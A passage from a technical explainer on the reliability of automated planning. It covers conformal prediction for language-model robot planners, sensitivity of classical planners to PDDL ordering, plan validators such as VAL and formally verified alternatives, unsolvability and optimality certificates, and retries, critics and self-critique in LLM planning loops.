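The system needs a threshold for these scores. To find one, the researchers collect a calibration set of n scenarios and label the correct option in each. For every scenario they compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high value means that the model did badly. They sort these values from lowest to highest. If the acceptable failure rate is ε, they take the value q at position

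k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scenario, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 19 calibration scenarios and an acceptable failure rate of 20%, k is 16. If the 16th value is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

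The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 19 others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 16/20, or 80%, chance of being among the lowest 16, in which case the correct option is in the set. The argument requires the scenarios to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one distribution. The model does not have to be accurate or well calibrated.

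The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set could give a threshold that drops correct options too often. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a more cautious setting, which ensures the chosen success rate for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling the scenarios took between an hour and a half and four hours.

For plans with several steps, each calibration scenario gets a single value, based on the step where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability. A threshold that admits the correct action at that step also admits it at every other step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

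In one test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, which the prompt revealed only in part. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, KnowNo's plans were correct 76% of the time and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. Without a person's help, the robot completed only 38%. But KnowNo asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials, so a person had to stay nearby almost all the time.

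A less suitable model makes the robot ask more often. In kitchen scenarios with a target of 85%, PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 both reached 87% correct plans, but the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5. The guarantee also requires that people answer correctly, that the prompt describe the relevant objects, and that the robot be able to carry out the chosen actions. It applies to the average over many scenarios, so in a particular case the set may contain only one option that is wrong, and the robot then acts on it without asking.

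Later systems have tried to ask fewer questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to produce sets with only one option whenever the correct action was already in the set. They tested it on missions in a simulated grid, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. With a target of 95%, the original model had to ask at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM to 9.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model better at the task. Half of the missions still needed help at some point.

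In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a model that interprets images and text considers what the user might want before it scores the options, taking into account details such as whether the person is left-handed. This made the scores more useful and lowered the rate of requests for help.

Asking fewer questions is an advantage only if the robot still asks when it should. *DROM* (2026), a system for robot arms, uses conformal prediction to determine whether a request matches one of the robot's skills. For 20% of the requests that needed several skills, the prediction set contained only one skill, so the system wrongly treated those requests as clear.

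The assumption that calibration and test scenarios come from the same source is the hardest to ensure in practice. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applied the method to agents that follow directions through buildings, using one score for each complete route. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which the set contained the correct action at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. That share fell below the target in buildings that the calibration set did not include. Wang and colleagues also tested their model in a new setting, a smaller grid with traffic cones and toy cars. It still produced correct plans in 98% of 80 missions, although the theorem does not guarantee success in a new setting.

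KnowNo also needs the model's token probabilities, which many hosted models' APIs do not provide. Other scores can replace them, such as how often each option appears in repeated samples, but drawing 20 samples per decision takes 20 times the computation of drawing one.

### Reordering a PDDL file

Classical planners are also sensitive to changes that should make no difference. The order of actions in a PDDL domain, or of preconditions in an action, has no meaning. But it can affect which states a search generates first, and so which of two equally promising states the planner explores first.

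In *Problem Assumption 2*, part of an article on how researchers compare planners, Howe and Dahlman (2002) tested 13 planners on 410 problems from a planning competition in 2000. They made ten versions of each problem by randomly reordering the actions and preconditions. A planner unaffected by order would solve all versions of a problem or none, but every planner solved only some versions of at least 14 problems. The table shows five of the planners, which the article identifies by letters. The last column gives the problems with mixed results as a share of the problems the planner solved in at least one version.

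| Planner | All versions solved | None solved | Only some solved | Share affected by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 318 | 74 | 18 | 5% |
| L | 112 | 284 | 14 | 11% |
| M | 212 | 148 | 50 | 19% |
| J | 150 | 124 | 136 | 48% |
| E | 111 | 132 | 167 | 60% |

Planner E's success on one version was weak evidence that it would succeed on another, even though both versions described exactly the same problem.

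These planners are now more than 20 years old, but a later study also found large effects. In *On the Effective Configuration of Planning Domain Models*, Vallati, Hutter and colleagues (2015) looked for orders that made planners faster. Even Parking, the simplest of their seven domains, allows about 500 trillion orders, far too many to try. So they used SMAC, a program that tests some orders, learns to predict how well others will work, and tests the most promising ones next. It had up to five days for each combination of planner and domain, and about 500 training tasks. They then compared the resulting order with the original on about 50 new tasks, with a limit of 300 seconds per task.

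| Planner and domain | Solved with original order | Solved with tuned order |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Tetris | 16.7% | 51.9% |
| LPG, Tetris | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| LPG, Matching-Bw | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| Mercury, Rovers | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Yahsp3, Depots | 87.8% | 100% |
| Jasper, Parking | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Yahsp3, Parking | 35.7% | 32.1% |

The table over-represents large effects. In many of the 42 combinations the order made little or no difference, and in a few the tuned order did slightly worse on the new tasks. SMAC was searching for unusually good orders, so its results show how much order can matter. Howe and Dahlman's random orders are a better guide to what an accidental change might do.

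In three domains, the new order changed which planner was best. In the blocks world, for example, LPG beat Yahsp3 with the original order but lost to it with the tuned ones. Small differences between planners in a competition may therefore depend partly on how someone happened to arrange the file, and the same could apply to comparisons between classical planners and language models.

Users can guard against accidental changes in order by sorting the file the same way before every run. Files that differ only in order then give the planner the same input, though the sorted order may not be a good one. Requests in English have no such standard form.

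### Judging difficulty in advance

Even with a fixed search order, nobody can say in general how long a search will take. When a classical planning task consists of a fixed list of true-or-false facts and actions, deciding whether it has a solution is PSPACE-complete. This means a program can decide it using memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the task, and every other problem solvable within such a limit can be translated into a planning task. No known method solves all these problems in time that grows polynomially.

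One reason is that a task with a short description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 1,048,575 for 20. Finding a short plan can also take a very long time, because each fact added to the task can double the number of states.

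PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical tasks are much easier. But users have little way to tell how much longer a running search will take. The heuristic estimate, which stalled briefly in the three-block example, can stay the same for a long time. If the task has no solution, a complete planner may have to explore every reachable state before reporting this, so a user who has waited 29 minutes may not know whether a plan is a minute away or doesn't exist.

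Experience with similar tasks is the best practical guide to whether a planner will succeed. SMAC similarly uses earlier runs to predict how well a planner will do with an untested order. Such forecasts can be useful on average, but a planner that normally solves a task just under the time limit can still fail after a harmless change to the file.

A language model's finishing time is easier to predict than a symbolic planner's because the provider or user limits the length of the model's output, but this limit doesn't make the tasks easier. A model limited to 65,536 output tokens cannot write out the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, although it could write a short program that prints it.

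The success of the model's plan is harder to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues found that success rates on GAIA were lower, as expected, for questions that need six or more steps than for those that need one or two. On the harder questions, the agents' confidence was also slightly less reliable and their costs less predictable. Users therefore have somewhat poorer information about the tasks most likely to fail.

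A task's difficulty for one kind of planner is also a poor guide to its difficulty for the other, as the opposite results in Spanner and Rovers showed.

### What the user has to foresee

A sound classical planner returns only valid plans, so its users don't need a confidence score for a plan's validity. They can't be sure, however, whether the planner will return a plan or how long it will take. A delivery company can prepare for this by setting a time limit and keeping yesterday's routes as a fallback.

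A language model nearly always returns a plan, but the company must also judge whether the plan is valid. Good discrimination between valid and invalid plans would show which ones need a closer look. Some risk would remain, because even if the model is perfectly calibrated, about five of every 100 plans with a confidence of 95% will fail.

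## Validity: checking a plan against an action model

When there is an action model, a validator determines whether a plan is valid by following the plan through the model, so nobody has to rely on a prediction. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the plan.

### Following the plan step by step

The validator reads the domain, the problem and the plan, and takes the starting state as its current state. It then does the following for each action in the plan:

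1. It looks up the action's name in the domain to find the schema, the general definition with parameters. If there is none, the plan is invalid.
2. It checks that the action has the right number and types of objects, and puts them in place of the parameters.
3. It checks that every precondition holds in the current state. If one does not, the plan is invalid.
4. It removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the facts that it makes true.

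In the notation of Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, the new state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that action a deletes and adds. Deletion comes first, so a fact in both sets is true afterwards. After the last action, the validator checks the goal.

The table shows this for the valid plan in the three-block task.

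| Action | Preconditions | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | ontable a, ontable b, on c a, clear b, clear c, handempty |
| unstack c a | on c a, clear c, handempty | ontable a, ontable b, clear a, clear b, holding c |
| put-down c | holding c | ontable a, ontable b, ontable c, clear a, clear b, clear c, handempty |
| pick-up b | handempty, ontable b, clear b | ontable a, ontable c, clear a, clear c, holding b |
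| stack b c | holding b, clear c | ontable a, ontable c, on b c, clear a, clear b, handempty |
| pick-up a | handempty, ontable a, clear a | ontable c, on b c, clear b, holding a |
| stack a b | holding a, clear b | ontable c, on b c, on a b, clear a, handempty |

The last state contains both goal facts, "on a b" and "on b c", so the validator accepts the plan. The tempting plan has the same first two actions and then continues like this:

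| Action | Preconditions | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up a | handempty, ontable a, clear a | ontable b, ontable c, clear b, clear c, holding a |
| stack a b | holding a, clear b | ontable b, ontable c, on a b, clear a, clear c, handempty |
| pick-up b | handempty, ontable b, clear b | Error: "clear b" is false |

The validator stops at the fifth action. If the plan had ended after the fourth, every action would have been applicable, but the plan would still have been invalid because the goal condition "on b c" would have been false.

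### Why checking is easier than finding

A validator only has to test the next action in the plan, whereas a planner has to choose between actions at every state. For the valid plan above, the validator tests 14 preconditions and two goal facts. With ten blocks, putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers takes at most 36 actions. Each action has at most three preconditions, so the validator makes about a hundred tests, even though the task has about 105 million states.

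The work of checking a plan grows in proportion to the plan's length, so checking is slow for enormous plans, such as the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Most plans that people use are far shorter.

### VAL and its error reports

The best-known validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). They developed it at the University of Strathclyde for the third International Planning Competition in 2002. The planners entered in that competition produced over 5,000 plans, according to *Validating plans with continuous effects* (Howey and Long, 2003).

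The competition used a new version of PDDL with numbers and durations, and teams could easily have interpreted its rules differently. A proof that a planner is sound does not prevent such differences, because the proof relies on how whoever wrote it interpreted the rules. VAL checked all the plans against one interpretation, and entrants also used it to find mistakes in their planners.

In its simplest mode, VAL only reports that a plan has failed. It can also report which action failed and which facts have to change. For the tempting plan, it would report that "clear b" has to be true before the fifth action. Inserting "unstack a b" and "put-down a" at that point makes all the actions applicable, but "on a b" is no longer true at the end, so VAL would report that it has to be. Adding "pick-up a" and "stack a b" gives a valid plan of ten steps, four more than necessary.

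The advice led to a valid plan but not a good one, because it covers only the failed condition. Howey and colleagues call it the first stage of a repair, since it does not account for how new actions might affect the rest of the plan. They meant it for people who write plans by hand. They also used VAL in planning operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2. A program can also send such reports back to a language model and ask for another attempt.

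### Time and continuous change

Actions that take time can overlap, and some conditions must hold for an action's whole duration. VAL splits each of these actions into a start event and an end event, and checks those conditions between the two.

Quantities that change continuously are harder to check. In an example from Howey and Long, a generator must run for 100 time units and burns one unit of fuel per time unit. It holds only 60 units, so the plan has to refill it from two spare tanks of 25 units each without letting it overflow. Fuel flows out of a spare tank quickly at first and then more slowly. If the plan opens the first tank after five time units, the generator contains

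V(t) = 55 + t − 0.04t²

units of fuel, where t is the time since the refill began. The refill ends at t = 25. At both its start and its end the generator contains 55 units, so a validator that looked only at those two moments would find nothing wrong. But between t = 6.9 and t = 18.1 the amount is above 60, with a peak of 61.25. VAL finds the overflow by solving for the times at which V(t) reaches the limit. Opening the tank after 6.25 time units instead of five would avoid the problem.

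VAL can solve such equations when the quantities follow polynomials or certain exponential functions. Scala, Percassi and Vallati (2026), in *PPS*, use a simpler method for PDDL+, an extension of PDDL in which the environment can also change without the planner acting. Their program simulates the plan at fixed intervals, by default one time unit, so its result depends on the interval the user chooses. For an invalid plan, it reports the first inapplicable action, lists the unmet goals and estimates how far the plan is from meeting them. Few other tools can check PDDL+ plans.

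### Checking the validator

A validator can contain bugs too, and if it accepts an invalid plan, people may discover the mistake only when they carry out the plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in both VAL and INVAL, a validator that Patrik Haslum wrote to follow the definition of PDDL more closely.

The most serious bug made VAL confuse different facts. If an action required `(P OA OB)` and the state contained only `(P O AOB)`, VAL treated the precondition as true, because the object names in both facts run together as "OAOB". Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition tasks. INVAL could run forever on domains with circular type definitions.

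The wrong verdicts had not shown up on the competition tasks, so thousands of apparently successful checks did not prove that VAL was correct. For their own validator, Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore defined valid plans mathematically in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. They then wrote an efficient checking procedure and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan fits the definition.

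To understand what the validator does, a reader needs to understand only the definition of a valid plan, not the optimised code. The definition takes 50 lines, while the corresponding code takes 224 lines in VAL and 163 in INVAL. To guard against mistakes in the definition, Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved facts that should follow from it, for example that a well-typed plan never produces a state with undeclared objects.

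They compared the three validators on plans that Fast Downward had found for competition tasks. The table shows each validator's longest time on a single plan, in seconds, for five of the domains.

| Domain | VAL | INVAL | Verified validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.048 | 0.360 | 0.024 |
| Rovers | 0.088 | 0.856 | 0.116 |
| Openstacks | 0.188 | 1.832 | 0.344 |
| VisitAll | 0.528 | 50.992 | 1.304 |
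| NoMystery | 0.628 | 49.916 | 4.992 |

The verified validator was much faster than INVAL and usually close to VAL in speed. The NoMystery figures probably overstate VAL's performance, because it accepted only 37 of the 50 plans and apparently crashed on the others. For most uses, a verified validator is worth a delay of a few seconds.

Users still have to trust some parts that have not been proved correct, including the code that reads the PDDL files. If that code misreads a precondition, the validator checks the plan against the wrong task.

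Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended the approach to actions with durations. Their validator agreed with VAL on every plan they tested from the 2014 competition domains. It was slower than VAL but never took more than a second. It calculates times as exact fractions. VAL instead requires the user to set a minimum gap between interfering actions, and can reject a valid plan if the gap is too large. Their validator does not cover continuous change, so it could not check the generator plan.

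### Proving that no plan exists

A validator's verdict applies to one plan. Another plan might still work if that one is invalid, and a better plan might exist even if it is valid. A validator can't check a planner's report of "no solution" because there is no plan to test.

To make such an answer checkable, a planner can produce a certificate, a piece of evidence that a separate program can verify. Nicodemus explains the simplest kind for unsolvable tasks, an inductive certificate. It describes a set of states that meets three conditions:

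- The starting state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- Every action that is applicable in a state in the set leads to a state in the set.

No sequence of actions can leave such a set, so none can reach the goal.

For example, a worker in the Spanner domain might start at the gate with one usable spanner and two loose nuts to tighten, and be unable to go back for more spanners. This starting state belongs to the set of states in which the worker is at the gate, no spanners lie there, and there are fewer usable spanners than loose nuts. No goal state is in the set, because a goal state has no loose nuts and the number of usable spanners cannot be below zero. Tightening a nut uses up one spanner and removes one loose nut, so there are still fewer usable spanners than loose nuts afterwards. The task therefore has no solution.

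This description is short although it covers many states, but in the worst case no description this compact exists. The set of all reachable states is a certificate for any unsolvable task, but describing it can take as much space as listing every state. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, point out that short certificates for every unsolvable task would imply NP = PSPACE, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. But planners can produce certificates of manageable size for many practical tasks. Wang and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, developed a method for tasks with durations and a formally verified program to check the result.

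A more flexible kind of certificate is a proof built from small steps about dead states, which no plan can pass through. One rule is that if two sets contain only dead states, so does their union. If the proof shows that the starting state is dead, the task is unsolvable. A planner can use this format to combine arguments from several heuristics.

Helve, the program that checks these proofs, had a critical bug. For one type of proof step, it was supposed to check that one set of actions is contained in another. Instead, it compared the second set with itself, so it accepted every step of this type. Nicodemus showed how a proof could use the false statement that the set of all actions is contained in the empty set to conclude that no action leads out of the starting state. Another restriction in Helve blocks that proof, but Helve would accept a modified version for certain solvable tasks.

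Nicodemus found the bug while writing a replacement in Lean with a proof of correctness. In January 2026 the replacement could not yet check real certificates because it lacked code for representing sets of states. Existing checkers also rely on Fast Downward to translate the PDDL, so they would not detect an error in the translation.

### Proving that no plan is cheaper

A planner can use similar means to certify that a plan is optimal. One method adds a budget to the task. If the plan costs 6, the planner must certify that the same task is unsolvable with a budget of 5.

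In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) instead let the planner record a proof as it searches. To show that every plan costs at least B, the planner gives a condition on pairs (s, c), where c is the cost of reaching state s. It proves that the condition holds for the starting state with cost 0, that actions preserve it while the cost is below B, and that no goal state with a cost below B meets it.

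For the three-block task, B is 6, and a suitable condition is

c + d(s) ≥ 6

where d(s) is the number of actions still needed from s. At the start this is 0 + 6. An action increases c by 1 and reduces d by at most 1, so the sum never falls. In a goal state d is 0, so c must be at least 6. In a large task nobody knows every d(s), but the search can use lower estimates from its heuristic if it can justify them in the proof.

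Dold and colleagues write the proof in pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over 0/1 variables, such as 2x + y + z ≥ 2. Verified programs can already check such proofs. The paper also shows how to adapt A\* to produce them, with modest overhead for two types of heuristic. According to Nicodemus's thesis of January 2026, nobody had yet implemented the certificates.

LeanPlan instead uses a proof about the search program that covers all its future plans. Certificates are more practical for an existing planner, whose code may be too large and complicated to verify. They show that one answer is correct even if the planner has bugs.

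### Bugs in classical planners

Classical planners sometimes give wrong answers. Abdulaziz and Kurz found a case in Madagascar, a well-known planner that translates planning problems into SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. For a chosen limit h, Madagascar writes a formula that should be satisfiable exactly when a plan with at most h steps exists, where a step can contain several actions if they do not interfere with each other. A separate program, a SAT solver, then looks for a solution to the formula.

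Abdulaziz and Kurz wrote their own translation, proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, and compared it with Madagascar's on competition tasks. In at least 24 tasks from variants of the Rovers and PARCPrinter domains, Madagascar's formula had no solution although a plan within the limit existed. Madagascar had ruled out valid plans by adding incorrect constraints on which actions can occur together. VAL could not have caught this error because there was no plan to check. A user might have concluded that a short plan was impossible and settled for a longer one.

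The verified translation is a useful reference but cannot yet replace Madagascar's. The program has about 1,200 lines and its proof about 17,500. The program often ran out of memory, and in the Logistics domain the solver found solutions to only 358 of its formulas, compared with 986 of Madagascar's.

Metamorphic testing checks a planner without a verified reference by comparing its answers on related tasks. For example, if a planner reports an optimal cost of 10 for a task, and an action of cost 1 leads from the starting state to a new one, the optimal cost from the new state should be at least 9. If the planner reports 8, at least one of its two answers is wrong. *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to planners that are supposed to return optimal plans. *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi Agent Path Finding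 Algorithms* (2026) applies it to programs that plan routes for several agents, changing the maps and the agents' positions to find missed solutions and suboptimal ones.

Even a classical planner's plans are worth validating. Linköping University's student guide *Running Planners* warns that most planners are research prototypes and may contain bugs. Students often find strange bugs because they use more varied domains than the planners' developers do, so tests need to cover unusual domains as well as standard ones.

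### Checking a language model's plan

VAL and the verified validators can check a language model's plan without modification if the plan is a list of PDDL actions and the task has a PDDL model, as in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues.

Methods for certifying unsolvability and optimality are harder to apply to language models than plan validation is, because they rely on a planner that records the reasons for its conclusion. When GPT-o1 wrongly answered that a task had no solution, it provided no certificate. A user who doubts such an answer can give the task to a classical planner that produces certificates. A language model could also try to write a certificate, which the checker would check in the same way as any other.

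A plan written in prose has to be converted into a list of actions before it can be checked, and the conversion can change the verdict. For example, in "Move C out of the way, then put B on C and A on B," the first part becomes "unstack c a" followed by an action that puts C somewhere. The prose allows that action to be either "put-down c" or "stack c b". The first gives the valid six-step plan. With the second, the next action, "pick-up b", fails because C is on top of B.

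A converter can also hide a mistake. The plan "Put B on C, then A on B" does not work in the three-block task because C is still on A. If another language model does the conversion, it might add the missing steps, and the validator would then accept a plan that the first model never wrote. The validator's verdict applies only to the converted list, so the user should carry out that list.

It is safer to ask the language model for PDDL actions directly and to reject any line that does not match an action and objects in the task. If there is no PDDL model, someone has to write one before these tools can help, and an error in it can let a bad plan pass.

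## Who does the checking: validators, self-critique and retries

A validator can also be part of the planner. A program can pass each plan from a language model to a validator, release the plan if it is valid, and otherwise prompt the model for another. Such a system is sound even if the model rarely generates a valid plan, but it is incomplete because it can release only plans that the model generates.

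### What retries can achieve

If a model has a 30% chance of writing a valid plan on each try and the tries are independent, all ten of ten tries fail about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so the system succeeds about 97% of the time. But a model can also average 30% by having a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, in which case more tries help only with the tasks it can solve.

| Tries | 30% chance on every task | 60% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest |
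|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Real models often resemble the last column. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solved competition mathematics problems on 27% of tries on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them. The estimate from the measured success rates for each problem is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, would have had limited benefit because it tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' success rates.

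Failed tries don't show that a task has no solution, and the model's answer is a poor substitute for a proof. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 blocks-world tasks and gave them to OpenAI's o1-preview. The model correctly labelled 27 of them unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. With obfuscated names, it correctly labelled only 16% of the unsolvable tasks and called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Handing the task to a complete classical planner once the tries run out would make the combined system complete.

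### When the checker makes mistakes

Many tasks have no PDDL model, so people use less reliable checkers, such as software tests or another language model. Suppose 30 of every 100 plans are valid, and a checker accepts every valid plan and 10% of invalid ones. It accepts the 30 valid plans and seven of the 70 invalid ones, so about 19% of the plans it accepts are invalid.

Iyengar derives a formula for this situation. Let p be the chance that a plan is valid, τ the share of valid plans that the checker accepts, and f the share of invalid plans that it accepts. The chance that it accepts any given plan is s = τp + f(1 − p), and the chance of ending up with a valid plan within N tries is

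(τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of accepted plans that are valid, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one plan. More tries increase only the second factor. In the example, the first factor is 0.81, so even unlimited tries would give a valid plan only 81% of the time.

The result is worse if the model cannot solve some of the tasks. Suppose it has a 60% chance of producing a valid plan on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. With one try, 19% of its accepted plans are again invalid. With up to ten tries, it keeps submitting invalid plans for the impossible half until the checker wrongly accepts one, which happens on 65% of those tasks. Across all tasks, the system releases a valid plan 47% of the time and an invalid one 36% of the time, so 43% of the released plans are invalid. If the checker rejects the first two plans for a task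 and accepts the third, the third is more likely to be invalid than valid.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in programming. They sampled programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then used a larger set to find the faulty programs that had passed. The programs that passed the standard tests were faulty more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited tries, some of these models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each faulty program, the best number of tries was often five or fewer. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use a weak model at all.

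Taking a majority vote of several checks works only if the checks make different mistakes. Suppose a language model used as a checker accepts a valid plan in 90% of checks. One in five invalid plans is plausible enough that the checker accepts it in 80% of checks, and the checker always rejects the other invalid plans. If 30% of the plans are valid, 71% of those accepted after one check are valid. With a majority vote of very many checks, the checker accepts all the valid plans but also all the plausible invalid ones, so the share of accepted plans that are valid falls to 68%. Iyengar found that real models often make the same mistakes. For a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight language models judged the answer correct. On that set, adding judges could lower the share of accepted answers that were correct, but this did not happen on a set of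 science questions.

Retries do little harm in PDDL planning because a validator almost never accepts an invalid plan (f is close to zero).

### The LLM-Modulo proposal

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a general design for such systems. It works as follows:

1. The language model receives the task and writes a candidate plan.
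2. Several critics examine the plan. Hard critics check correctness, for example with VAL or a program that adds up the costs. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences.
3. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can release it. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' comments into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

A language model can serve as a soft critic and can convert a plan into the format each critic needs. But it cannot be a hard critic, because the system's soundness depends on the hard critics. A critic can simply reject the plan, name one error, list all the errors, or suggest a better sequence of actions. The controller can also prompt the model for a different kind of plan if it keeps repeating the same idea.

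People help write the action model once for each domain and help specify each task, but they do not take part in the retries. Excluding them saves time and avoids the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues. Someone who repeatedly prompts a model may likewise steer it to the answer without noticing.

A language model with VAL as its critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback solved 82% of blocks-world tasks and 70% of tasks in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It solved only about 10% in a version of blocks world with obfuscated names. VAL checks renamed tasks as easily as the originals, but the model rarely wrote a valid plan. A follow-up, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), states more generally that the critics provide soundness, while completeness depends on whether the model can generate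 all the relevant candidates.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that when a classical planner can solve a task, it may need orders of magnitude fewer resources. In the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, Fast Downward solved all 600 small blocks-world tasks in an average of 0.12 seconds, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and solved 97.8%. The advantage of LLM-Modulo is that a task does not have to fit the input language of a single planner. For a trip, for instance, a program can check the budget while another critic assesses whether the sights are varied enough.

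Newer models have made the claim in the paper's title outdated, but the design does not depend on that claim. A better model finds valid plans for more tasks and needs fewer rounds, while the guarantee stays the same.

### Models that check their own plans

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 can check its own answers. Many researchers had expected models to be able to do this because checking a plan is computationally easier than finding one. Stechly and colleagues doubted that this argument applies to a program that does not compute the answer step by step. They gave GPT-4 100 tasks from each of four domains. These included graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, and the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24. In the set-ups with feedback,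 GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Set-up | Blocks world | Obfuscated blocks world | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 40 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 55 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sound checker says only "wrong" | 60 | 10 | 38 | 36 |
| Sound checker names the first error | 87 | 8 | 37 | 38 |
| 15 tries without feedback, sound checker | 68 | 9 | 40 | 28 |
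| 25 tries without feedback, sound checker | 72 | 14 | 44 | 42 |

Self-critique made the results worse in three of the four domains. When tested separately as a checker, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans in the obfuscated blocks world and 113 of 118 correct colourings. In a loop, a checker like this rejects good answers, and the model then replaces them with worse ones.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that having enough tries and a sound checker matters much more than what the feedback contains. Three of the columns support this, but the blocks world column doesn't. GPT-4 solved 87% of the blocks world tasks when VAL reported the first error, compared with 68% for the same number of tries without feedback. With 100 tasks, a 19-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

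A later study from Google DeepMind had much more success with self-critique. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise and revise its plans for up to ten rounds, and compared this with the same loop using a validator. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks | First plan | With self-critique | With a validator |
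|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, 3–5 blocks (vote of five checks) | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocks world, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Obfuscated blocks world (vote of five checks) | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Harder Logistics tasks | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

The instructions made a large difference. The prompt contained the PDDL domain and told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them, and write down the resulting state, which is essentially what a validator does. On a separate set of blocks-world tasks, self-critique with this prompt raised the success rate from 56% to 79.5%. The rate was 74.4% without the domain definition and 64% without either the definition or the three-step procedure. When the prompt no longer asked the model to verify each action, the rate was 57.5%, barely better than with no critique.

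Even with good instructions, the model follows the procedure less exactly than a program would. In one check, printed in full in the paper, the model correctly accepts a plan, but its record of the state lists the same block as both clear and not clear. Across the experiments, the most common remaining error was accepting an invalid plan, and the model very rarely rejected a valid one. GPT-4 had the opposite problem with obfuscated tasks.

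In the first row of the table, self-critique does almost as well as the validator, failing on 10.7% of tasks compared with 8.5%. But the user can tell which tasks failed only with the validator, because a model that checks its own plans may approve an invalid one.

More capable models seem to be better at checking plans. Self-critique raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5% on the smaller blocks-world tasks, but it did not help the much smaller Gemma 2 27B on those tasks. In the open models that Huang and colleagues tested, validating plans was one of the skills that improved with model size and longer reasoning. The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer to a planning question was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgments were right 50% of the time,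 so the models contained some information about validity that their answers did not reflect.

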